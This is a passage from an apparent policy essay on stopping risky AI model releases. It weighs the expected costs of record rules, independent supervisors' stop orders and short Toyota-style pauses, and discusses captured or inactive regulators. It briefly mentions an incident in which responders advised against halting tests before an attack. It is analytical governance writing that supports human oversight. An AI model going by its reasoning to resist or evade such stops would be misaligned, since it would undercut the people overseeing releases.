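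Releasing on Monday therefore costs the lab an expected $50 million (0.05 × $10 billion × 0.1), which is less than the cost of waiting. The expected damage to everyone, including the lab, is $500 million, five times the cost of waiting. A chief executive who fully believed the engineer could still serve the shareholders by releasing the model.

Under a rule that only requires a record, the engineer writes her objection, and the chief executive has to answer it and sign the decision before Monday. That might be enough if the chief executive hadn't understood the flaw. If the problem is money, the record helps only if it makes a release more expensive for the lab. It might, because a court may award victims more if it reads a signed decision to override a specific warning. In this example, the lab's share of the damage would have to rise from 10 per cent to more than 20 before waiting became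 cheaper. Without liability laws, the record would mainly help investigators decide whom to blame.

Under a stop rule like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the engineer takes her finding to a supervisor who doesn't report to the chief executive. The supervisor halts the release for two weeks, and the lab can appeal. The delay costs the lab $100 million whether or not the flaw was serious. If the supervisor ordered 20 such stops on equally good evidence, 19 would probably be false alarms. The 20 stops would cost $2 billion in total and prevent one loss of $10 billion.

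With these figures, stopping is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 100 is right. If the engineer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5 per cent when it is really 0.5 per cent, each stop costs twice what it saves. If the extra tests would miss half of the serious flaws, more than one alarm in 50 must be right. A stop rule replaces the chief executive's estimate with the supervisor's, which improves decisions only if the supervisor's estimate is better or takes account of harm that the lab can ignore.

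Shorter stops would be justified even with many more false alarms. A two-day stop is the closest a lab could come to Toyota's cord. If two days were enough for the decisive test, the delay would cost about $14 million, and it would be justified if one alarm in 700 were correct.

If a two-week delay costs a lab $100 million, the lab loses about $7 million a day. Paying the AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary penalty of up to $2 million a day would be cheaper for it than obeying, but paying the maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would be more expensive.

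### Captured supervisors and unused powers

The example leaves out some downsides of delay. A lab that waits may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a new model may have better safeguards than the old one people use in the meantime. A government review can also become a bottleneck. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a check on releases has real force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The US testing centre, with its $10 million a year, is far from having that capacity.

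The person who can order a stop may also come to share the lab's point of view. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books while Enron was paying it millions. US regulators let Boeing do much of the checking on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a fund that all the labs contribute to, and making them wait before taking a job at one. They concede that supervisors will still depend on the lab for information, and that most people who can do the work have worked for a lab or hope to. Strictly banning such people would leave the job to someone who can't understand the evidence.

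A supervisor can also be independent and well informed and still never act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its lesser powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Stopping an AI release causes a loss that everyone can see the same day, while the disaster it prevents leaves no trace. Because most alarms are false, a supervisor who lets a release go ahead will usually turn out to have been right.

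Toyota's workers avoid this problem because they pull the cord so often that doing so takes no courage. A lab could imitate them by holding practice stops, like fire drills, and by making short pauses routine when a test gives an odd result. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". But no such rule helps when the people closest to the problem see no reason to stop. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's incident responders advised against halting the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.
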